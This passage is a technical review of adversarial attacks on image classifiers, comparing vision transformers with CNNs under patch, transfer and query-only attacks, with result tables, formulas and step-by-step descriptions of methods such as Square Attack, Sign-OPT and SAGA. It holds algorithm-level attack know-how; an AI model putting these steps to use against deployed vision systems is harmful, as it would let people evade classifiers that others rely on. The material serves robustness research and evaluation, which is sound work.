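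With up to four patches covering at most 10% of the image, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Bai and colleagues suspected the data augmentation, because DeiT-S had trained with three strong methods and ResNet-50 with none. They retrained ResNet-50 with different combinations of the three:

| Augmentation for ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under texture patches |
|---|---|---|
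| None | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| RandAugment | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| CutMix and RandAugment | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| All three, as for DeiT-S | 76.4% | 48.6% |

CutMix alone was enough to close the gap. It cuts a rectangle out of one training photograph, pastes it into another, and divides the label in proportion to the areas. A picture of a dog with a tenth of its area replaced by part of a cat picture is labelled 90% dog and 10% cat. Training then penalises the network for classifying the image by the small rectangle alone, and the network has to use other evidence when the rectangle hides the dog's head. A texture patch is also a small region that looks like another class, so CutMix trains the network on a similar problem. MixUp blends two whole photographs and RandAugment distorts a whole photograph, so neither trains the network as directly to resist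 such patches.

The ResNet-50 with all three methods is the closest match to DeiT-S in augmentation, and the two nearly tie at 48.6% and 47.7%, respectively. With up to ten patches, the best ResNet-50 kept 34.5%, 5.6 points more than DeiT-S. The original 28-point lead therefore came from training.

These results are compatible with those of Gu and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 was also trained with CutMix. The texture attack can only use ready-made textures, so it can't adjust single pixels to raise one token's attention score. It therefore hardly tests the weakness that a gradient attack on an aligned patch exploits.

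### Attacks designed for attention

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, designed an attack for transformers. It picks the image patch that receives the most attention from other tokens in the fifth layer, then changes that patch to maximise

cross-entropy loss + α · (attention that the patch receives, summed over layers)

The first term of the attack's objective rewards misclassification, and the second, with a small weight α of 0.002, increases the model's attention to the patch. When the gradients of the two terms conflict, the attack removes the conflicting part. CNNs have no attention scores, so against them the attack picks the patch with the largest average gradient.

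The table gives robust accuracy when the attack could change one patch. For these figures, Fu and colleagues chose the patch with their own method but used only the cross-entropy loss.

| Transformer | Robust accuracy | CNN | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 4.0% | ResNet-18 | 12.7% |
| DeiT-S | 6.3% | ResNet-50 | 24.0% |
| DeiT-B | 22.1% | ResNet-152 | 22.6% |

The two smaller transformers did clearly worse than their counterparts, while the largest transformer performed almost the same as its counterpart. Adding the attention term lowered DeiT-B's accuracy from 22.1% to 19.0%, so most of the damage comes from concentrating an ordinary gradient attack on one patch. The choice of patch matters little for DeiT-S, which still had 7.4% accuracy when the attack picked one at random.

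The models were official releases with different training recipes, so this comparison is less well controlled than Gu and colleagues'. Adversarial training with whole-image perturbations of up to 4/255 also helped against patches, but not enough. Under a one-patch attack, it raised accuracy to 22.5% for DeiT-Ti and 23.5% for ResNet-18. With two patches, their accuracy was only 6.3% and 11.6%, respectively.

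*Give Me Your Attention* points out a flaw in Patch-Fool's attention term, which uses the attention weights after the softmax. The derivative of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a). If the attacked token starts with a weight of 0.001, the derivative is also about 0.001, so the gradient almost vanishes when the attacker needs it to raise the weight. The paper's own attack, Attention-Fool, maximises the scores before the softmax, across all layers and heads. One version aims to increase the attention the attacked token receives from every token, and another only from the class token, which determines the label. Both use a smooth maximum, so the attack can concentrate on the heads that are easiest to manipulate.

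The next table gives the lowest robust accuracy under any version of the gradient attack with one aligned 16×16 patch. The ResNet results cover only the cross-entropy versions.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Patch in the corner | Patch in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | 31.1% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 13.1% | 11.7% |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel input | 82.0% | 39.8% | 42.3% |

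A corner patch covering half a percent of the image defeated ViT-B almost completely. But the corner position favours the ResNet, which lost another 18 points when the patch moved to the centre. With the patch in the centre, the ResNet did worse than the DeiT-B that uses larger images, on which the same patch covers only 0.17% of the area.

Gu and colleagues also found that central patches fooled ResNets most often, even when the object was in a corner, while DeiT was about equally vulnerable wherever the patch was placed. A fair comparison should therefore test several patch positions or let the attacker choose one.

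The effect of Attention-Fool's attention loss depends on the optimiser. With plain PGD, adding it to the cross-entropy loss lowered ViT-B's accuracy under a corner patch from 13.5% to 2.6%. With momentum, which averages past gradients, cross-entropy alone lowered accuracy to 3.1%, and adding the attention loss lowered it to 0.1%. For DeiT-B, adding the attention loss with momentum lowered accuracy from 16.8% to 13.1%.

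### Concentrated and scattered changes

DeiT can be more robust than ResNet to tiny changes across the whole image but less robust to adversarial patches. Fu and colleagues traced the shift between these results by letting the attack alter 0.5% of all pixels, about 250, and varying only the number of image patches that could contain them.

| Patches that may contain the 250 pixels | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
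|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 16 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 32 | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| All 196 | 3.6% | 0.2% |

The altered pixels did more harm to DeiT-S than to ResNet-50 when they were concentrated in one patch, but the reverse was true when they were scattered over the image. The switch happened at about 16 patches, where the accuracy of both models was already close to zero.

The attack's strength also affects which model is more robust. With one patch and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each value, DeiT-S kept 66.8% and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. At 128/255, DeiT-S kept 14.5% and ResNet-50 kept 24.6%.

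Gu and colleagues disagree with Fu and colleagues about weak patches. At a limit of 8/255, one patch fooled Gu and colleagues' DeiT-S 4.1% of the time and their ResNet-50 2.9%, so the transformer was slightly worse even against weak patches. These rates are far lower than the losses that Fu and colleagues measured, partly because Fu and colleagues attacked the most influential patch. Fu and colleagues' ResNet-50 had also not been trained with DeiT's recipe, which may explain why the two studies rank the models differently.

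### Large patches and plain occlusion

A patch can also cause errors simply by hiding the object. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) can be used to check for this because it compares optimised patches with random ones on 127 models. It uses ten optimised patches of 50×50 pixels, each covering about 5% of the image. Each patch was optimised to make AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet all predict a particular label, such as "banana".

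With the optimised patches, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.2% to 11.3% and ResNet-18's from 69.7% to 28.9%. GoogLeNet, an older CNN not used to make the patches, fell from 69.7% to 46.9%, but it predicted the target label on only 9.0% of images, so most of its new errors were not the intended ones. Across the 127 models, accuracy under random patches closely followed clean accuracy, but accuracy under the optimised patches followed it less closely.

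Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, made no such comparison. They took a method for hiding people from CNN-based detectors, which adds realistic fabric creases to a patch, and adapted it to ViT classifiers that decide whether a picture shows a person. They measured success as the share of pictures of people that the model labelled "non-person".

| ViT-B/16 model | Attack success rate |
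|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 40.04% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 66.40% |
| DINO | 99.97% |
| DINOv3 | 65.17% |

Cools and colleagues list separate patch training for each ViT, so their experiment mainly shows that the method used on CNNs also works on ViTs. They present it as evidence that patches transfer from CNNs to ViTs, but it isn't evidence that a finished patch does. In Gu and colleagues' tests, single 16×16 patches made for one model fooled another at most 2.2% of the time.

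The patches were also very large. *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual size at less than 3% of the pixels, but these patches began at about 30% of the image area and could grow during training. A piece of plain cardboard that size might also make a classifier miss a person. With 1,000 classes, a targeted attack can help to separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from that of occlusion, because occlusion rarely produces one particular wrong label. Yang and colleagues found that plain patches were poor at targeted attacks for this reason. With only two classes, every missed person counts as a success. Cools and colleagues leave tests with random and non-adversarial patches to future work, so occlusion alone may account for an unknown part of the 40% to 99.97% success rates.

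The DINOv3 result is also hard to interpret because the paper gives two different figures for the model's performance without a patch. In the fine-tuning results, the model recognised only 68.6% of people, and the 31.4% it missed would count as successful attacks. The table of attack results gives an accuracy of 94.2% before the attack. The patch accounts for roughly 34 or 59 points of the 65% success rate, depending on which figure applies.

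## Attacks that transfer between CNNs and transformers

A patch optimised for one network rarely fools another. Small changes spread over the whole image transfer more often. In 2021 the first large tests of transfer between CNNs and transformers found low rates, and a proposed defence relied on them. In later tests with better attacks and more varied models, low transfer looked much less dependable.

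### Transfer rates on ImageNet

Mahmood and colleagues defined the transfer rate from a surrogate i to a target j as

t(i → j) = (1/m) · Σₖ 1[ fⱼ(Aᵢ(xₖ)) ≠ yₖ ]

Aᵢ(xₖ) is the adversarial version of image xₖ computed on the surrogate, and the bracket equals 1 if the target mislabels it. Each pair was tested on m = 1,000 images that both models classified correctly, so the target's ordinary errors don't count. The rate for each pair is the highest of those from FGSM, PGD and MIM, all run at a budget of 0.062.

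An attack computed on ResNet-50 caused ViT-L-16 to mislabel 188 of 1,000 photographs that both models had labelled correctly, a transfer rate of 18.8%. The rate from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 was 86.7%. Perturbations made on ViT-L-16 transferred to ResNet-50 43.7% of the time, more than twice the rate in the opposite direction.

| Surrogate | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | BiT-M-R50x1 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
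|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| ViT-L-16, 512-pixel input | 28.0% | 43.4% | 34.3% | 28.4% | 23.2% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |

(One sentence in the paper describes the rows as targets, but the caption and the paper's own examples treat them as surrogates.)

Mahmood and colleagues concluded that attacks usually transfer well within a family and poorly between families. The second row is an exception, because perturbations made on the 512-pixel ViT-L-16 fooled ViT-B-16 and ResNet-50 at almost the same rate (28.0% and 28.4%). Shrinking an image from 512 to 224 pixels for the other models probably blurs away part of the perturbation. A difference in input size can therefore reduce transfer as much as a difference in architecture.

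Transfer rates also depend on the attack. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* (2021), PGD transferred from ResNet-50 to ViT-L-16 only 5.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for single-step FGSM and 18.8% for MIM. PGD is far stronger than FGSM on the network it attacks directly, but its many steps can fit the perturbation to details that other networks don't share.

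### Possible causes of the asymmetry

Spatial frequency is one possible explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks made on several other models, including ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, transferred well to ResNet-50. They suggest that those models respond to a wider range of frequencies than ResNet-50, so perturbations made on them would also cover the frequencies ResNet-50 is sensitive to. Their comparison did not include a plain ViT, so the explanation may not hold for ViT-L-16.

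The ResNets may also be easier targets. Perturbations from BiT-M-R50x1 fooled ResNet-50 24.7% of the time and ViT-L-16 only 8.4%, although BiT is a CNN and so isn't a neutral surrogate. Mahmood and colleagues plotted how each model's label for one ImageNet photograph changed as they added random and adversarial noise. The ViTs tolerated random noise well, while the ResNets' labels soon changed. The transfer tables do not include random noise of the same size, so some of the 43.7% may come from ResNet-50's sensitivity to any change of 16 grey levels.

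Two other results suggest that the asymmetry is not specific to attention and convolution. ResNet-50 and BiT-M-R50x1 are both CNNs, yet the transfer rate was 55.3% from ResNet-50 to BiT and 24.7% from BiT to ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the asymmetry between the two families reversed. Perturbations from ResNet-56 fooled ViT-L-16 15.3% of the time, while those from ViT-L-16 fooled ResNet-56 9.9% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the ViT was again the better surrogate, with a transfer rate of 13.0% compared with 5.3% for the ResNet.

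Shared pre-training data could also affect transfer. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from ViT-L-16 fooled BiT-M-R50x1 42.5% of the time but ResNet-56 only 13.0%. Both targets are CNNs, but only BiT had the same ImageNet-21k pre-training as the ViT. The two CNNs also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the shared data.

### A defence built on low transfer

If an attack on a ViT rarely fools a CNN, a defender might gain from using both. Mahmood and colleagues paired a ViT with a BiT model and picked one at random to label each input. They rejected majority voting because an attacker can defeat it without fooling every model. They also rejected flagging every disagreement as an attack because this flags many clean images too. On ImageNet, they paired the 512-pixel ViT-L-16 with BiT-M-R152x4, and random selection gave a clean accuracy of 85.37%.

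A simple calculation makes this look useful even against a white-box attacker. MIM fools the ViT on every image, and the result transfers to the BiT model 26.3% of the time. With each member answering half the queries, the attack succeeds

(100% + 26.3%) / 2 = 63.15%

of the time, leaving a robust accuracy of 36.85%. But the calculation assumes that the attacker ignores the second model. To test a better-informed attacker, Mahmood and colleagues designed the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), which follows both gradients at once:

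xⁱ⁺¹ = xⁱ + s · sign( a · ∇L_CNN + b · φ ⊙ ∇L_ViT )

Here s is the step size, a and b set the weight of each model, and φ is a map of how strongly the ViT attends to each part of the image. SAGA succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 74.0% on CIFAR-10.

The attack's success depends heavily on the weights a and b. With equal weights on ImageNet, the BiT model's accuracy fell to 0.2% but the ViT's fell only to 56.7%, so the BiT gradient evidently dominated the sum. Giving the ViT gradient 99% of the weight reduced their accuracies to 12.0% and 13.3%. These average 12.7%, which implies a success rate of 87.3%, but the paper reports 91.8% and does not explain the difference. Either rate rules out the pair as a white-box defence, since even the lower one means that at least 74.7% of the altered images fooled both models.

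### How much came from choosing at random

The pair was much more robust to black-box attacks than ViT-L-16 alone. Mahmood and colleagues tested both with RayS, a decision-based attack, using up to 10,000 queries per image. With the pair, robust accuracy rose from 14.5% to 81.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.9% to 58.0% on ImageNet. They attribute the improvement to low transfer of attacks between the two models.

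Low transfer can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result. If RayS attacked the ViT in the pair as effectively as it attacked the ViT alone, and nothing transferred to the BiT model, the ViT would keep 14.5% accuracy and the BiT model 100%, an average of about 57%. The pair kept 81.0%, so RayS must have become worse at fooling either member.

The random choice of model plausibly explains this result. RayS uses only the returned labels to decide where to search next. If an altered image fools the ViT but not the BiT model, the label depends on which model receives the query. The attack may then abandon a useful direction because the query went to the other model. Randomly switching between any sufficiently different classifiers could have the same effect, whether or not one of them uses attention.

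The same calculation is less decisive for ImageNet. The pair would keep about 63% with no transfer, and about 50% with the 26.3% transfer rate measured for MIM. The observed 58.0% lies between these values, so low transfer could explain most of the result. However, RayS perturbations may transfer at a different rate from MIM's, and the team did not run RayS on BiT-M-R152x4 alone.

Zheng and colleagues tested a simpler kind of randomness, adding a little random noise to each query. This mainly made attacks need more queries and reduced their success only slightly. Under a fixed limit of 10,000 queries, an attack that needs more queries can run out before it succeeds, which can look like greater robustness. But slight noise is a much smaller disturbance than switching to a different network, and it probably would not produce a result like 81.0% alone, since RayS still succeeded more than 70%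 of the time against every defence in those tests.

A fair test would compare the random pair with a fixed combination of the same models, such as an average of their outputs, and with a random choice between two ViTs. Mahmood and colleagues used random selection in all their ensemble defences, so their results don't separate the effect of random selection from the effect of combining different architectures.

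Their other black-box attack comes closer to isolating the difference between the models. The attacker uses the target to label the training images, trains a surrogate on those labels, and attacks the surrogate. Both members of the pair label nearly all CIFAR-10 images correctly, so random switching hardly affects the surrogate's training. The pair kept 57% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for ViT-L-16 alone. But the surrogate was a ViT, which would favour the BiT member. If the ViT member still kept 30.8%, the BiT member must have kept about 83%, more than the pair. An attacker could train one surrogate of each kind and run SAGA on both.

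The surrogate's training also made a large difference in the preliminary tests for this attack. When the attacker had 10% of the training images, ViT-L-16 kept 53.0% accuracy if the surrogate was a ViT-B-32 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, but 92.4% if the ViT-B-32 had no pre-training. With a VGG-16 surrogate, ViT-L-16 kept 84.4%, so a CNN can be a better surrogate than a poorly trained model from the target's own family.

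### ConvNeXt and Swin

Mahmood and colleagues compared ViTs only with ResNet-type networks. Zheng and colleagues also included a modern CNN, ConvNeXt, and a transformer with local attention, Swin. They tested three sizes each of ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin, giving 12 models and 144 surrogate–target pairs, including each model paired with itself. They attacked ImageNet photographs at an L-infinity budget of 0.03, or nearly 8 grey levels. Their attacks included DI²-FGSM, which randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, and RAP, which looks for perturbations that still work after a further change chosen to weaken them.

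Every model was vulnerable to attacks made on others in its own family. Transfer between families only partly followed the split between convolution and attention. Of the other families, ConvNeXt had the highest transfer to ResNet, which is also convolutional. But attacks also transferred well between ConvNeXt and Swin, even though Swin uses attention in every block and ConvNeXt has none.

ConvNeXt, a CNN, shares many weaknesses with Swin, a transformer, and attacks transfer well between them. This is good evidence against attention as the deciding factor, because if it were, ConvNeXt should behave like ResNet and differ from Swin. The experiment is much weaker evidence for any particular alternative. ConvNeXt's designers modelled its layout and training recipe on Swin's, so the high transfer could come from either or both. Zheng and colleagues assume that the models have the same training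 data and objective, but augmentation, optimiser and length of training could still differ.

They proposed a different way to predict transfer, called adversarial divergence. For each model, they estimate a probability distribution over the perturbations that fool it on a given image x. Two such distributions, p and q, can be compared with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_δ p(δ | x) · log( p(δ | x) / q(δ | x) )

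The result is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. As a toy example, suppose that perturbations come in only two kinds, fine and coarse. If 80% of the perturbations for both models are fine, the divergence is zero. If the share is 80% for one model and 20% for the other, the divergence is

0.8 · ln 4 + 0.2 · ln(1/4) ≈ 0.83

Real perturbations have many thousands of values, so their distributions have to be estimated with a trained model, and Zheng and colleagues normalise the result. Model pairs with high transfer had low adversarial divergence, which fits the idea that both models are vulnerable to similar changes.

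This measure describes how similar two models are, but not whether attention, training or layout made them similar. Using it to explain transfer is nearly circular, because the explanation is that attacks transfer when they resemble attacks on the target. An attacker could still use it to leave near-duplicates out of a group of surrogates or, with query access to the target, to adjust a surrogate until the two models' perturbations become more alike.

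### Transfer methods designed for ViTs

Attackers have also tried to make ViTs better surrogates. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, argued that an attack should take account of both patches and self-attention. An attention layer outputs A·V, the attention weights times the values, so an ordinary gradient follows two routes:

d(A·V) = dA · V + A · dV

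Their Pay No Attention method drops the first term by treating the attention weights as constants when computing the gradient, although the network still uses them to make its prediction. A companion method, PatchOut, updates only a random subset of the image patches at each step. Both methods make the perturbation less dependent on one network's exact pattern of attention.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested many under the same settings: 1,000 images, an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. The undefended targets were four CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3) and four models the paper classes as transformers (ViT, Swin, PiT and Visformer). PiT shrinks its grid of patches in deeper layers, and Visformer uses convolutions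 in its early layers.

The table averages their results by family for attacks computed on a ViT. The transformer column leaves out ViT itself.

| Method | Principle | Four CNNs | Three other transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay No Attention with PatchOut | Skip the attention gradient and vary the patches | 58% | 60% |
| SAPR | Shuffle the tokens before each attention layer | 63% | 63% |
| TGR | Scale token gradients and remove extreme ones | 69% | 69% |
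| ATT | Rescale gradients layer by layer and drop selected patches | 70% | 75% |
| FPR | Vary the attention maps and reuse earlier token values | 73% | 64% |
| LL2S | Randomly vary redundant parts such as attention heads and tokens | 84% | 86% |

Methods designed for ViTs fooled CNNs about as often as they fooled other transformers. With Pay No Attention and PatchOut, the success rate was higher on VGG-16 (69.3%) than on any transformer except the ViT surrogate. ATA, which concentrates on the patches and pixels that receive the most attention, fooled VGG-16 87.0% of the time but Swin only 8.4%. An attack tailored to attention therefore won't necessarily transfer to other networks that use attention.

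The comparison doesn't include a plain MIM attack on the same ViT, so it can't show how much each method added. The success rates also count every wrong label on the altered images, including any errors the target would have made without an attack, which matters more for low rates than for high ones.

### The remaining gap from ResNet to ViT

Wang and colleagues also tested many attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. In the next table, the CNN column shows the average for VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3, and the transformer column shows the average for all four transformers.

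| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | Three other CNNs | Four transformers | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 29% | 12% | 7.5% |
| MIM | 50% | 23% | 14.5% |
| BSR | 94% | 77% | 54.3% |
| MEF | 94% | 82% | 68.4% |
| DRA | 97% | 82% | 75.3% |
| OPS | 99% | 95% | 90.6% |

The better methods are designed to find changes that don't depend on one network's details. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image before each gradient calculation. MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high under small further changes. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of natural images more closely. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image.

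MIM was the strongest attack in Mahmood and colleagues' transfer tests. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it transferred poorly to transformers, and the gap between CNNs and transformers was 27 points. With OPS, the gap was about four points. Transformers therefore resisted attacks made on a CNN mostly because those attacks were weak. The plain ViT remained the hardest target for all six methods, so architecture or training still makes some difference. Several of the better methods need more computation than MIM because they compute many gradients per step.

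Using several surrogates also improves transfer. Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3 together, with a basic method that combines their outputs. Although all four surrogates were CNNs, the average success rate on the four transformers rose to 54%, compared with 23% for MIM on ResNet-50 alone. The best method in this group, MBA, samples many versions of the surrogate's weights and reached 71%. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that methods work better together. The best of their 98 two-method combinations paired varied image transformations with several surrogates, and its success rate averaged 78.5% across their targets.

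Targeted attacks are a harder test because the model must output the class the attacker chose, so ordinary mistakes rarely count as successes. Wang and colleagues allowed 300 steps for each attack and used ResNet-50 as the source model. A method called SU succeeded against ViT only 0.9% of the time. L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine at each step, reached 41.5% on ViT, 84.3% on Swin, 93.6% on Visformer and between 79.4% and 88.6% on the three other CNNs. It therefore transferred better to Visformer than to any of those CNNs, and much worse to ViT, although Wang and colleagues class both Visformer and ViT as transformers.

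## Attacks that only query the model

An attacker who can send images to the target model can use its outputs to improve a perturbation step by step. Unlike a transfer attack, this doesn't require a surrogate that shares the target's weaknesses. In the broadest comparison of such query attacks, ViT and ConvNeXt resisted most of them better than ResNet and VGG did. But much of the ViTs' lead over ResNet-50 disappears when each model is tested with the attack that works best on it.

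Researchers measure the attacker's effort in queries per image. The query budget is the maximum allowed, and an attack that reaches it without success fails. The average query number is the mean number used. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues average it only over the images on which the attack succeeded.

### Searching with confidence scores

Square Attack, the score-based part of AutoAttack, runs a random search guided by the confidences that each query returns:

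1. Cover the photograph with vertical stripes, each of which shifts every colour value up or down by the full budget ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each of the three colour channels, choose +ε or −ε at random and give the perturbation that value throughout the square.
3. Query the model and compute the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class.
4. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen. Otherwise, go back to the previous image.
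5. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the margin drops below zero or the queries run out.

The earlier photograph of a dog has scores of 0.71 for dog and 0.22 for wolf, a margin of 0.49. A square that changes the scores to 0.66 and 0.25 cuts the margin to 0.41, so the attack keeps it. If the next square gives 0.68 and 0.25, the margin rises to 0.43 and the attack discards that square.

Like FGSM, Square Attack changes each pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, either +ε or −ε. Changing a whole square at once reduces the number of queries needed, because a 50×50 square contains 7,500 values across three colour channels. Squares may also work better against CNNs than ViTs, since a convolutional filter responds to a small block of neighbouring pixels.

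Other score-based attacks estimate the gradient by adding small random changes to the image and measuring how much the scores change. The best ones in BlackboxBench also use information from a surrogate model. Even these are much weaker than white-box attacks when only small changes are allowed. When each pixel value could change by at most one grey level, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of images against ResNet-50. With the same limit, white-box PGD fooled ResNet-50 on almost every image in tests by Benz and colleagues. With a limit of 32 grey levels, almost every score-based attack reached a 100% success rate.

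### Searching with labels alone

A decision-based attack sees only labels, so ray-search methods measure progress by distance. For a direction θ, let

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λ · θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can use binary search to find the distance at which an image's label changes. If the image is still a "dog" at distance 0 and something else at distance 40, the attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the interval from 40 to about 0.04.

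The attacker then looks for a direction in which the boundary is closer. A full binary search for every candidate would be expensive, so an attack called Sign-OPT spends only one query on each. It nudges θ by a small random vector u and queries the image at the old distance along the new direction. If the label there is already wrong, the boundary must be closer in that direction. After J nudges, the attack combines the answers:

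v = (1/J) · Σⱼ sⱼuⱼ, where sⱼ = −1 if the label is wrong and +1 if it is still correct

θ ← θ − η · v

The update, with step size η, turns θ towards the nudges that brought the boundary closer. Another binary search then measures the new distance.

HopSkipJump starts from a misclassified image and uses binary search to find a point on the decision boundary between that image and the original. It then queries random points nearby and uses their labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. With this estimate, it steps further into the misclassified region and searches back towards the original from there. Newer label-only attacks build on the same ideas. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds information from surrogate models to ray search, and *GuidedRay* (2026) searches for more varied directions for targeted attacks.

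Most label-only attacks will find some misclassified image if the perturbation can be any size. Their success rates are therefore informative only when the distance from the original image is limited, and many studies compare these distances directly.

### Five undefended models under the same attacks

Benz et al. and Aldahdooh et al. included black-box attacks in their 2021 comparisons, and both judged ViTs more robust than CNNs overall. BlackboxBench, by Zheng et al., covers far more attacks, with 16 score-based and 13 decision-based methods. Zheng et al. ran untargeted attacks on five undefended ImageNet models, using 1,000 photographs, one from each class, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 and at most 10,000 queries per image.

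The measure of difficulty was the average number of queries divided by the success rate. A higher ratio is supposed to mean a harder target, and an infinite ratio means the attack never succeeded.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Ratio of queries to success |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | Low |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | Low |
| Inception-V3 | 77.3% | As high as the newer models' for some attacks |
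| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | High for most attacks |
| ConvNeXt | 83.6% | High for most attacks |

Inception-V3, a CNN that runs filters of several sizes in parallel, matched or exceeded the newer models under Sign-OPT and three score-based attacks. The paper shows the ratios only in a graph, so the size of the newer models' lead is uncertain. It calls the ConvNeXt model ConvNeXt-T in the text but ConvNeXt-S in its list of accuracies.

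The ratio itself can mislead, because the average query number leaves out failed attacks. Here are three invented models with a budget of 10,000 queries:

| Invented model | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Ratio | All queries spent per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 900 | 1,000 | 2,011 |
| B | 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 10,500 |
| C | 100% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The last column includes the 10,000 queries spent on each failed attack. Model B is the hardest target, since half its images survive. But its ratio is the same as A's, where a tenth survive, and half of C's, where none do. B's average is low because the attack succeeds only on its easiest images. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt may well be harder targets than ResNet-50, but separate success rates and query counts would be much better evidence than this ratio.

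Zheng and colleagues count only images that the model labels correctly before the attack, so clean accuracy does not directly inflate the success rates, but it does affect which images count. ConvNeXt classifies about nine more images per hundred correctly than VGG-19 does. If those extra images are difficult and close to a decision boundary, they would make ConvNeXt look easier to attack, so they are unlikely to explain its lead in robustness.

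### Pictures of decision boundaries

Zheng and colleagues attribute the newer models' resistance to simpler decision boundaries. To draw these boundaries, they took three photographs, computed the plane through them, and coloured each point by the model's predicted label. ResNet-50 and VGG-19 produced many small, broken regions, while those of ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt and Inception-V3 were larger and more continuous.

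In similar pictures for ResNet-50, images that took many queries to attack lay further from a decision boundary than those that took few, as one would expect if a random search has to move further to change the label.

However, the pictures are weak evidence about the difference between models. Changing every value in a 224×224 image by 0.03 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 11.6, while two photographs that differ by 0.3 in a typical value are about 116 apart. The attacker can therefore reach only a small area around each photograph, and most of the picture shows images that no attack within the budget could produce. The picture also shows only a plane in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and an attack can leave that plane.

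### What training contributes

Training may also explain the difference. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 in BlackboxBench matches the older training recipe that ConvNeXt's designers improved on. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt are usually trained with much stronger augmentation, so the comparison changes both the architecture and the recipe. ConvNeXt was also hard to attack even though it has no attention, which is another reason not to attribute the whole difference to attention.

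Training settings can change resistance to query attacks even within one architecture. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) trained ResNets on ImageNet with different learning rates, then ran Square Attack with 500 queries at 8/255 and a transfer attack with the same budget.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Square Attack | Robust accuracy, transfer attack |
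|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 47% | 12% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 65% | 30% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 34% | 11% |

The 22-point rise under Square Attack overstates the practical difference, because the comparison includes a badly trained ResNet with 47% clean accuracy. The difference between the two more accurate networks was only four points. Robustness to the transfer attack moved in the opposite direction throughout the table, which Zimmer and Karame attribute to smoothness. A query attack needs a larger perturbation on a smoother network, but perturbations made on other smooth networks transfer to it more easily. A model that resists one kind of black-box attack may therefore be vulnerable to another.

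### An attack adapted to patches

None of the 29 query attacks in BlackboxBench was designed for transformers. Zhou, Shi and Wang (2024), in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers*, suspected that this made ViTs look stronger than they are. Their attack, AdvViT, is a ray search that needs only labels, but it searches a much smaller space than Sign-OPT:

1. Divide the image into blocks of 16×16 pixels, the patch size of DeiT, and apply the discrete cosine transform to each block separately.
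2. Allow changes only to the 3×3 lowest frequencies in each block.
3. Give more of the change to blocks with strong texture, where people notice it less.
4. Run Sign-OPT on the remaining frequencies, and turn the result back into an image.

The restriction leaves 5,292 numbers to search instead of 150,528. A second version, AdvViT+, uses an improved ray search called Sign-OPT+.

Zhou and colleagues tested eight attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if it found a misclassified image within an L2 distance of 5.0 from the original, or about 3.3 grey levels per pixel value if the change is spread evenly. They allowed 4,000 queries per image in their tuning runs and state no other limit for the main test. In the table below, SurFree is an older label-only attack, and the last column gives the highest success rate among the eight attacks.

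| Target | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT+ | SurFree | AdvViT+ | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 67% | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| VGG-16 | 85% | 82% | 74% | 75% | 85% |
| DeiT-T | 24% | 68% | 68% | 84% | 84% |
| DeiT-S | 11% | 45% | 60% | 72% | 72% |
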